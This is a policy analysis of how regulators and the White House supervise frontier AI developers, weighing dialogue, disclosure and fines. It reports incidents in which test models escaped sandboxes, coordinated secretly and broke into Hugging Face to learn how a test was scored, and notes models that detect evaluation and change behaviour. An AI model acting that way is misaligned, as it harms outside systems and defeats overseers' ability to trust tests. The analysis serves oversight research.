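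Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were in testing. In October, a Commission official gave the Commission's view, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the escapes could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on either argument. Until one does, dialogue has the advantage that a company can explain what happened in its test environment without conceding that the Act applies there.

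### Dialogue with no law behind it

The White House began its own dialogue with developers in the autumn of 2026, without statutory backing. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, has four layers. Each company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

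WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The signatories were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to, so it will be hard to tell how much the accord changed. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. This gives the administration some leverage, but only if the companies believe it would support such a law.

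On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss how they would carry out the accord, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. The White House statement, reported by CNA, set these milestones:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models entering systems unexpectedly |
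| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

Within ten weeks, officials with no power to fine anyone had turned a page of general promises into a short list of milestones with dates. Outsiders can check some of these, such as whether a company has announced its process by the end of December. The quality of the controls is harder to judge, because the companies write the minimum standards and choose their auditors, who report to the companies' boards. The milestones in the White House statement do not include a report to the government, so the task force may learn whether an audit took place but not what it found.

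If a company misses a date, the administration can complain in public, call another meeting or ask Congress for a law, but it has no legal basis for a penalty under the accord. In June 2026 the AI Office could not compel answers either, but it had a law in place and a date on which its powers would begin. Companies that did not answer the Office knew that within weeks the same officials would be able to demand the information.

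### Three premises and their weak points

The argument for relying on dialogue, with or without a law to back it, rests on three premises: the company knows more about its models than the regulator does, it will share that knowledge more candidly in confidence, and correcting a practice early is more valuable than punishing it later. If all three hold, a regulator should start with dialogue and continue it for as long as the company keeps making changes.

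The company clearly knows more than the regulator. It trained the model, ran the tests and holds the logs. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety in June 2026, according to the headline of an Agence Europe report. A question from a regulator is also cheaper and quicker than an evaluation by outside experts.

Companies may know more than the regulator and still know too little. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She also confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office. The Commission could still have learned of some incidents from the press if the companies' reports missed them or arrived after the news coverage. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was late to see the connection, so dialogue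 with the company could not have brought the news out sooner.

The company's advantage also makes its answers hard to check. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three civil society groups made this point about the Act as a whole. They argued that its most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on evaluation results and the use of computing power. Uuk summarises the letter in a newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. The recommendation is sound whatever one thinks of the campaign, because a regulator that cannot test a model independently cannot tell whether a well-prepared answer is candid.

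The premise about confidentiality is plausible because a developer that describes a weakness in its safeguards is telling attackers where to look, and perhaps giving evidence to people who might sue it. Nuclear plant operators share the results of their peer reviews in confidence for similar reasons. Consistent with this premise, the Commission has said little about its talks. It did not publish the names of the companies that received the August requests, and its spokesman gave no details of its discussions about the break-ins, according to AFP.

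By the official's account, however, the larger providers held back in the year to August 2026, even though the talks were private and carried no threat of immediate penalty. Their lawyers may have worried that anything they shared would be in the AI Office's files once its powers began. If so, a promise to keep the talks from the public would not have helped much, because the companies feared the regulator itself. Confidentiality also prevents customers, competitors and watchdog groups from telling whether a dialogue is producing changes or has stalled, so an official who has let a problem drift faces no outside pressure to act.

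Early correction is especially appealing for frontier AI. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, fining its developer would come too late for the victims, whereas changing the safeguards before the model was released might have prevented the harm. Much of what a framework regulates is also technical detail that engineers can change in days once they accept the need.

The weakness of supervisory dialogue is that it may not lead to correction, or may do so too late. Hugging Face had announced the break-in sixteen weeks before the specific questions confirmed by Virkkunen were sent, and the Commission was still reading the replies in December. Part of that delay was unavoidable, since the AI Office had no powers until August and had to establish the facts. But developers can release new models in that time, so the answers may describe systems they have already replaced. A company that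 does not want to change anything can also use dialogue to gain time by giving polite, partial answers and waiting for the next question.

### The evidence from bank supervision

Banking offers the best evidence on whether this kind of supervision changes what companies do. Bank examiners in the United States have worked for decades in much the way the AI Office hopes to. They visit banks, question managers, give confidential ratings, and identify problems that the bank has to correct. If the bank does not correct them, examiners can move to formal enforcement.

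The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. A simple comparison would therefore show that heavily supervised banks are riskier, which could be mistaken for a result of the supervision. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) addresses this problem by comparing similar banks in different districts of the Federal Reserve, which has twelve. Records of supervisors' working time showed that the largest banks in each district received more attention than their size, complexity and risk would explain. The paper could therefore match a bank that was among the largest in its district with a very similar bank that got less attention because its district had several bigger ones.

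In this study, closer supervision reduced banks' risk without visibly reducing their growth or profit. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. This is encouraging for the debate about AI, because companies often argue that close supervision will slow them down.

The study gives only indirect support for dialogue. Every bank in it had a supervisor, so it compares more attention with less and cannot show what would happen without supervision. The examiners also had legal powers, and the study cannot separate the effect of those powers from the effect of conversation. Because a bank cannot refuse an examination, the examiners had much more access than a structured dialogue would give them. Economists can also measure a bank's risk from long records of loans and losses. Nobody has a comparable record for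 the severe risks in a safety framework, so a supervisor of AI developers would find it harder to know what to correct, and researchers would find it harder to tell whether the supervision had worked.

Silicon Valley Bank shows how the same system can fail. The California bank roughly tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, and collapsed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published the following month, found that the bank's managers had failed to manage their risks and that supervisors had not fully appreciated how serious the weaknesses were. Supervisors had seen many of those weaknesses, however, and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks.

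Interest rate risk helped bring the bank down. Examiners noted deficiencies in how the bank managed this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but were slow to turn them into a formal finding. When the bank collapsed, they had not finalised a planned downgrade of its rating and were still preparing an informal enforcement agreement. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The review partly blamed a policy shift under the previous head of supervision. Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter rules, so that part of the explanation deserves some caution, though the sequence of findings and delays is less open to dispute.

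Failed banks are also unrepresentative. When confidential supervision works, the bank quietly fixes the problem and nobody writes a review, so the public record makes dialogue look worse than it is. Hirtle and colleagues help correct for this because they studied ordinary banks as well as failed ones.

The bank's collapse weakens the assumption that early discovery leads to early correction. The supervisors had better access than the AI Office has used so far, and the legal power to go further. They spotted problems years ahead but kept talking to the bank as it grew. Because their findings were confidential, depositors and investors could not press the bank to fix the problems.

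The AI Office has much the same freedom to wait. Under Articles 91 to 93, it "may" open a dialogue, evaluate a model or request measures, but it need not take the next step when a company's answers stay incomplete. Unlike a structured dialogue, a request for information must set a deadline for the reply. The AI Office could therefore guard against the examiners' mistake by putting its most important questions into formal requests early, even when it is on good terms with the company.

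## Public disclosure

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners recorded problems that its depositors could not read about. Publishing the findings might have pushed the bank to fix them in 2021, or it might have started the run on deposits two years earlier. The effects of disclosing a company's safety conduct are similarly uncertain, because the regulator relies on people it does not control to do something useful with the information.

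### Who is supposed to react

Disclosure takes four forms, which differ in who receives the information and what the recipients can do.

| Form | Example in AI | Who is meant to react | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company publishes information about itself | A safety framework, or the report released with a model | Customers, investors, staff, courts, voters | The information is accurate, readers can compare companies, and their reaction costs the company something |
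| A company reports to a regulator in confidence | An incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services | Officials | Officials understand the report and have the power and the will to act |
| A regulator names a company | A public lawsuit by the Attorney General | Staff, customers, investors, other developers | The regulator has found something, and other companies fear being next |
| Outsiders rate companies | An index of safety practices | Investors, job candidates, journalists, legislators | The raters can see enough to judge, and somebody uses the ratings |

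Ordinary customers are probably the audience least likely to act on disclosures about frontier AI. The harms that safety frameworks address would mostly fall on people who never bought the model, so a customer who learns that a developer has poor safeguards against biological weapons has little personal reason to switch. Business customers have more reason to care about security, since a model that escapes its developer's tests could break into their systems too. Investors respond when a disclosure changes what they expect the company to earn, for instance by making a lawsuit or a delayed release more likely.

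Staff may be the strongest audience for public disclosures, because experienced AI researchers are scarce, can move to a competitor, and know enough to recognise an evasive safety report. Courts can impose penalties far more serious than a damaged reputation, but only after someone sues, and they need a specific statement to compare with the facts. Voters act slowly and through legislators, but they can change the rules for every developer at once.

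*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, relies heavily on this last route. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and government bodies checking their claims. By that standard, SB 53 could succeed even if no developer changed its conduct this year, as long as lawmakers learned enough to write a better law. Two of the report's writers have since joined Anthropic and the state office that receives the confidential reports, so the team knows the system well but is no longer entirely outside it.

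Confidential reporting resembles the AI Office's supervisory dialogue, except that a law specifies what a company must report and when, regardless of how well the company gets along with officials.

### What SB 53 makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides the information between the public and the state roughly as follows.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
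| The framework of a large developer, with a justification for material changes | Anyone, with redactions |
| A report with each new model on its intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results | Anyone, with redactions |
| Summaries of risk assessments on the internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services |
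| Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal government or state agencies |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| A yearly overview of incidents, anonymised and aggregated, from 2027 | The Legislature and the governor |

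The public therefore sees a developer's plans and its own account of its pre-release tests, while the state learns about what happens inside the company and what goes wrong. The yearly overview will be hard to write because there are only a handful of large frontier developers. A detailed account of an incident would identify the company despite the anonymity, but legislators would learn little from a vague one.

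The Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the statute sets no common format, tests or scale for the summaries. A system card that covers the listed items satisfies the duty. Two developers can therefore comply while publishing results that nobody can compare. This weakens the reaction of anyone who has to choose between companies.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. This understates the statute, which also makes the intentions binding and requires developers to summarise test results. But the criticism is right about verification, because the law does not assign any official to routinely check whether a published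 summary matches the company's records.

California also has hardly any way of publicly naming a company as noncompliant without suing it. The statute does not provide for a public warning or a published finding.

Some developers publish more than California requires. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's policy from this year commits the company to a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also promise public reports, but OpenAI may summarise or redact them to protect intellectual property or safety, and Google DeepMind reserves some disclosures about unmitigated public-safety risks for governments. Anthropic's promise to cover some internal models matters because an internal model can do damage before any release, as one did in July.

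### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face break-in

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, the news site that published the article, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Requiring a report in this case would not have made every such incident reportable, because here a developer's own models had got out of its control and broken into another company.

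The Institute for Law & AI was more cautious. It concluded that only the fourth of the statute's four categories, which covers models that deceive their developer, might apply to the incident. The models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test through theft, but the institute doubts that the incident meets every element of the definition.

One difficult element is that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute defines that risk by the scale of the harm and the conduct behind it, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The models' conduct resembles both examples. Whether it made catastrophic harm materially more likely is a matter of judgement, and the developer judges first because it holds the logs. SB 53 lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face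 could have tried to report this one, but the Office must review a developer's report and only "may" review anyone else's.

The gap was largely a legislative choice. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting every close call, which would take time and could leave the state with too many trivial reports. But the Legislature wanted incident reports partly so that the state could respond to emerging risks, and near misses are the best source of information about those risks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. Pho reports that by September Wiener was arguing that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier, stricter bill.

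Even if the break-in had been a reportable incident, the report would have gone to the state in confidence, exempt from California's public records law. At best, an anonymized version would have appeared in the 2027 overview. Under a wider definition of reportable incidents, officials would have learned of the break-in sooner, but the public learned of it for other reasons.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Under the proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential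 information. OpenAI also wants stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

The proposal closely fits the Hugging Face break-in and may be too narrow as a result. The day before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the break-in, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. That escape would probably fall outside OpenAI's definition unless the model had also threatened someone's confidential data. The quoted passage also requires monitoring, but the state would learn nothing from it unless the amended law also required developers to report what they find.

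### What OpenAI and outside investigators published anyway

After OpenAI named its own models, its staff gave more details in early August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They revealed that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two research nonprofits it had given access to, published their own findings.

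METR's investigation made public facts that no statute required anyone to disclose. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, a somewhat different motive from stealing answers, as early accounts had suggested. Outside engineers can learn from this, for example, that nominally separating agents does not keep them from coordinating.

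The investigation was much less useful for holding OpenAI to its framework. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had taken appropriate action on what it knew and when, which is the question that determines adherence. The reports therefore explain the models' behaviour in detail but do not establish whether OpenAI's employees saw warnings or skipped a safeguard that the company had promised. OpenAI chose the investigators and agreed the scope with them, and a company in that position has good reason to offer access to its models' logs before its managers' messages.

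The episode also doesn't prove that companies will disclose without being forced to. Hugging Face had already told the public about the intrusion and was investigating it, so OpenAI could either admit its involvement or wait for someone else to name it. KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that decided not to mention it, and no one in government could answer. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's involved tests going back to April. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the other companies to search their logs, or made it less embarrassing to admit an escape. Either way, some incidents had gone unpublished for months under a law that allowed it.

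### What outside ratings measure

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adapts the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a company that disputes its score can point to the judgement it thinks is wrong.

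Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
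| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The last column is more informative than the ranking. A company could reach 75 percent on governance using only practices that already appear in competitors' frameworks. Weak governance is therefore hard to excuse by arguing, as companies often do, that nobody yet knows how to manage these risks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which other industries have used for decades. The low figure for analysis does give the companies' argument some support.

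SaferAI scored documents, so a low score does not mean that a company behaves badly. A careful company with a short framework would score lower than a careless one with a long framework. The scores also reflect the raters' own idea of good risk management, since several of them work for the organisation that developed the benchmark. The ratings do establish fairly well that the frameworks specify little. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's internal work than for outside accountability.

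The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of a company's conduct in less depth. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks, current harms, governance and information sharing. A panel of outside experts reviews the evidence and assigns letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. No company received higher than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

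By July 2026 the index covered nine companies. KQED reported that the latest edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development when a model approached certain danger points. A reader who disagrees with the institute about existential risk may reasonably give that part of the grade less weight. The finding about weakened promises is easier to accept, because anyone can compare the old text with the new.

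It is unclear whether the ratings change anything. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Reputation seems to affect both for AI developers. However, four of the best-known companies weakened their promises to pause while the institute was grading them twice a year. The companies might have weakened their promises further without the index, and no study has compared rated developers with unrated ones.

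### Trade secrets, attackers and compelled speech

Companies object that mandatory disclosure exposes trade secrets, helps attackers, and forces companies to speak. xAI is raising two of these objections in a court challenge to another California law, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, that law has required developers of public generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. The summary covers twelve topics, such as the sources of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it.

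xAI argues that by making it disclose trade secrets, the state would be taking its property without compensation. The Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property, and the outcome usually depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep them confidential. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), xAI's claim is somewhat stronger because the law also covers systems released since 2022, whose developers had no notice of the duty to disclose.

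In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had made general claims about the industry without showing what was distinctive about its own data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that the ruling means xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and does not declare the law constitutional.

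OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without suing, which is the practical reply to xAI. But Sokhansanj describes both summaries, especially OpenAI's, as high-level and general. If a summary is so general that competitors can't learn anything from it, customers and researchers may not learn much either.

The trade-secret objection applies less to SB 53 because the law lets developers redact trade secrets. But developers decide what to redact, and the state would normally discover an excessive redaction only by demanding the unredacted text.

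The argument about speech matters more for safety frameworks. Under the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, governments can generally require companies to disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information if they have a reasonable basis for doing so. xAI wants the courts to limit this rule to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that such a ruling would put SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in doubt, along with long-established disclosure rules on finance, health and the environment.

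Bernal rejected xAI's argument for now, reasoning that the law gives people information they need to decide whether to use xAI's model or another one (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). California has argued similarly on appeal that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, 2026). *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the required summary to an ingredient label and notes that food manufacturers also resisted nutrition labels for decades.

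The comparison suits training data better than a safety framework. The source of a dataset is a fact about a product, while how a company "approaches" catastrophic risk is partly a judgement about the future, on a subject where people disagree, and mostly concerns people who are not customers. A court could uphold AB 2013 on Bernal's reasoning and still find SB 53 harder to defend. California's best answer is probably that SB 53 requires only an accurate account of what the company does, not any particular view of the risk.

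*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November the same court let California require figures on companies' own emissions and purchased energy under its climate disclosure laws, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the court was distinguishing measured facts from judgements about risk, lawyers challenging SB 53 will cite the ruling.

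The security objection is strongest when a report describes an unrepaired weakness, because an attacker who reads which requests get past a model's filters can use them the same day. This justifies withholding certain details, or delaying them until the developer has fixed the weakness, but not silence on whether an incident occurred, how serious it was, or whether the company followed its framework. Third-party reviewers could publicly report whether the company complied without exposing the sensitive material.

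### Evidence from workplaces, factories, restaurants and hospitals

The best evidence for disclosure concerns a regulator that names offenders. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares what happened after penalties just above and just below the cutoff. The violations on either side were about equally serious, so the main difference was the publicity.

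After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations at later inspections. They also had fewer injuries, so they had probably not just learned to please inspectors. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers responded mainly because they feared their workers' reaction.

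A similar policy could work on AI developers because their staff have unusual bargaining power and the companies watch one another closely, but it would also need official findings to publicize. The workplace agency's inspectors made thousands of findings against published rules, and its press releases reported violations that officials had established. By early December 2026, neither California nor the AI Office had announced a finding that a developer had broken its framework or the law behind it. Publicizing a request for information would put pressure on companies that may have done nothing wrong.

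Under the Toxics Release Inventory, American factories have had to report their own releases of certain chemicals since 1987, and the government publishes the figures for each plant. James Hamilton found that companies in the first publication, in 1989, lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Over the following decade, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half, and the inventory became a favourite example of regulation by disclosure.

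Later studies cast doubt on part of that fall. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that large reported reductions did not always match readings from government air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested that plants had not measured accurately. Plants that use less than a set amount of a chemical do not have to report it. Lori Bennear (2008) found that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that dropped below this threshold and stopped reporting, although they might still have been polluting.

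Both problems apply to AI almost unchanged. Developers write their own summaries, and SB 53's definition of an incident sets a threshold, so the state could record zero incidents in a year when several models escaped. AI also has nothing like a network of air monitors. The nearest equivalent in July was Hugging Face's own security team. Victims can independently check incidents that reach them, but not those that stay inside the developer's network.

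Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard evidence that a simple public score protects people. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade at the entrance. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, diners paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

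Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the health result in 2019 with more hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses, and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the same method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. The re-analysis removes the main evidence that the grades made anyone healthier, though it does not prove that they were useless.

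This should lower expectations for grades in AI, where conditions are less favorable. A diner sees a restaurant's grade, which is based on an inspector's visit, while deciding where to eat. The diner can easily go elsewhere and personally bears the risk. A user of an AI model rarely sees a safety grade, and that grade is based largely on what the company has published. Researchers struggled to measure the effect of restaurant grades even with thousands of restaurants and years of hospital records, so nobody is likely to measure the effect of grading nine AI developers on catastrophes that have not happened.

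Hospital report cards did harm, at least at first. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how sick the patients were. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. The report cards helped match patients to suitable hospitals. But surgery shifted towards healthier patients, apparently because doctors could see risks that the adjustment missed and avoided patients who might raise their published death rates. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest patients.

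Where a hospital could turn away sick patients, an AI developer can choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model in them, and when a new version is different enough to need testing again. If a published result decides how customers and regulators treat the company, it can use each of these choices to improve the result without making the model safer. The hospitals had to report every operation and every death. Under SB 53, developers summarise the assessments that their own frameworks call for, which leaves more room for selection.

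A model's own behaviour may also make the disclosed figures unreliable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and argues that disclosure loses its effectiveness when the system under review can game the review. The argument rests on one author's ratings of six governance arrangements, which Rost offers as hypotheses, but the underlying problem does not depend on them. A company could publish every test result honestly and still mislead its readers, because the model behaved differently in the test than it would elsewhere. Rules on accuracy and redaction cannot correct that error, since the developer does not know about it either.

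## Fines, orders and market restrictions

An authority can impose sanctions whether or not customers, staff or voters react to what a company publishes, but it must first prove a breach. The possible fine depends heavily on the jurisdiction. California sets a fixed maximum per violation, while the European Union's maximum rises with the company's sales.

### What a breach can cost

California's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The clause sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that neglect their own reporting duties.

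The clause does not explain how to count violations. If a developer left a model on the market for 100 days without a promised safeguard, a court could count one violation or 100, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $100 million.

New York's RAISE Act allows penalties on the same four grounds. From 1 January 2027, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026)). Illinois set the same amounts in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). The Illinois law also penalises developers that fail to obtain the independent audit it requires (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). But the duties to follow a framework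 and to have an audit start only in January 2028, so until then Illinois cannot penalise a developer for breaking its framework.

| Law | Highest fine | Who decides | Power to keep a model off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues | None in the penalty clause |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A developer may not operate without a filed disclosure statement |
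| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues | As in New York |
| EU, AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; interim orders in urgent cases |

The American maximum fines used to be higher. New York's amendments cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and California's legislature also reduced its cap to a tenth of the original. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). A developer that spent $500 million on computing power would have risked up to $50 million for a first violation and $150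 million for a later one.

The disclosure statement in New York and Illinois is closer to a registration than a licence to operate. The New York State Senate text requires a developer to give its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not evidence that a model is safe. A developer that operates without a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill set the same daily amount.

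### Fines under the AI Act

The 3 percent limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million, so it will determine the maximum for nearly every developer large enough to owe California a framework. European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaches the Act's rules on general-purpose models;
- ignores a formal request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
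- refuses a measure that the Commission has requested, such as withdrawing a model;
- denies the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate.

A provider can therefore be fined for obstructing the Commission even if its model is safe. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) points out that the powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered.

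The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", usually a sum for each day a company fails to comply, but the only penalty it expressly empowers the Commission to impose is a fine. A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

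When setting a fine, the Commission must take account of any commitments the provider made in a code of practice, and any that the Commission made binding after the provider offered them in a structured dialogue. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. A signatory that kept its commitments but still breached the Act can presumably ask for a reduction, because it tried to comply in the way the Commission had approved. A signatory that broke them is in a weaker position, because negligence is easier to prove when a provider has put in writing what it ought to do. Punto Informatico notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, so it would have no Code commitments to cite in its favour.

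### The procedure, step by step

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure the European Commission follows, from asking questions to imposing a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the AI Office gained its powers.

1. The Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before it opens proceedings. For an evaluation, it can demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.
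2. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a finding that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act.
3. The Commission opens proceedings with a view to a possible fine. It is free to decide whether and when to do this.
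4. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
5. The provider has at least 21 days to answer in writing. Its answer may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes that only supply evidence. The Commission can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires.
6. Once it has the findings, the provider can ask to see the file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Normally only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it has named in advance may read the other documents in full, and they may not pass on what they learn. The Commission's internal documents stay closed.
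7. The Commission adopts a fine, or closes the case by decision if it finds no grounds for one. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, that company may comment before the Commission closes it.
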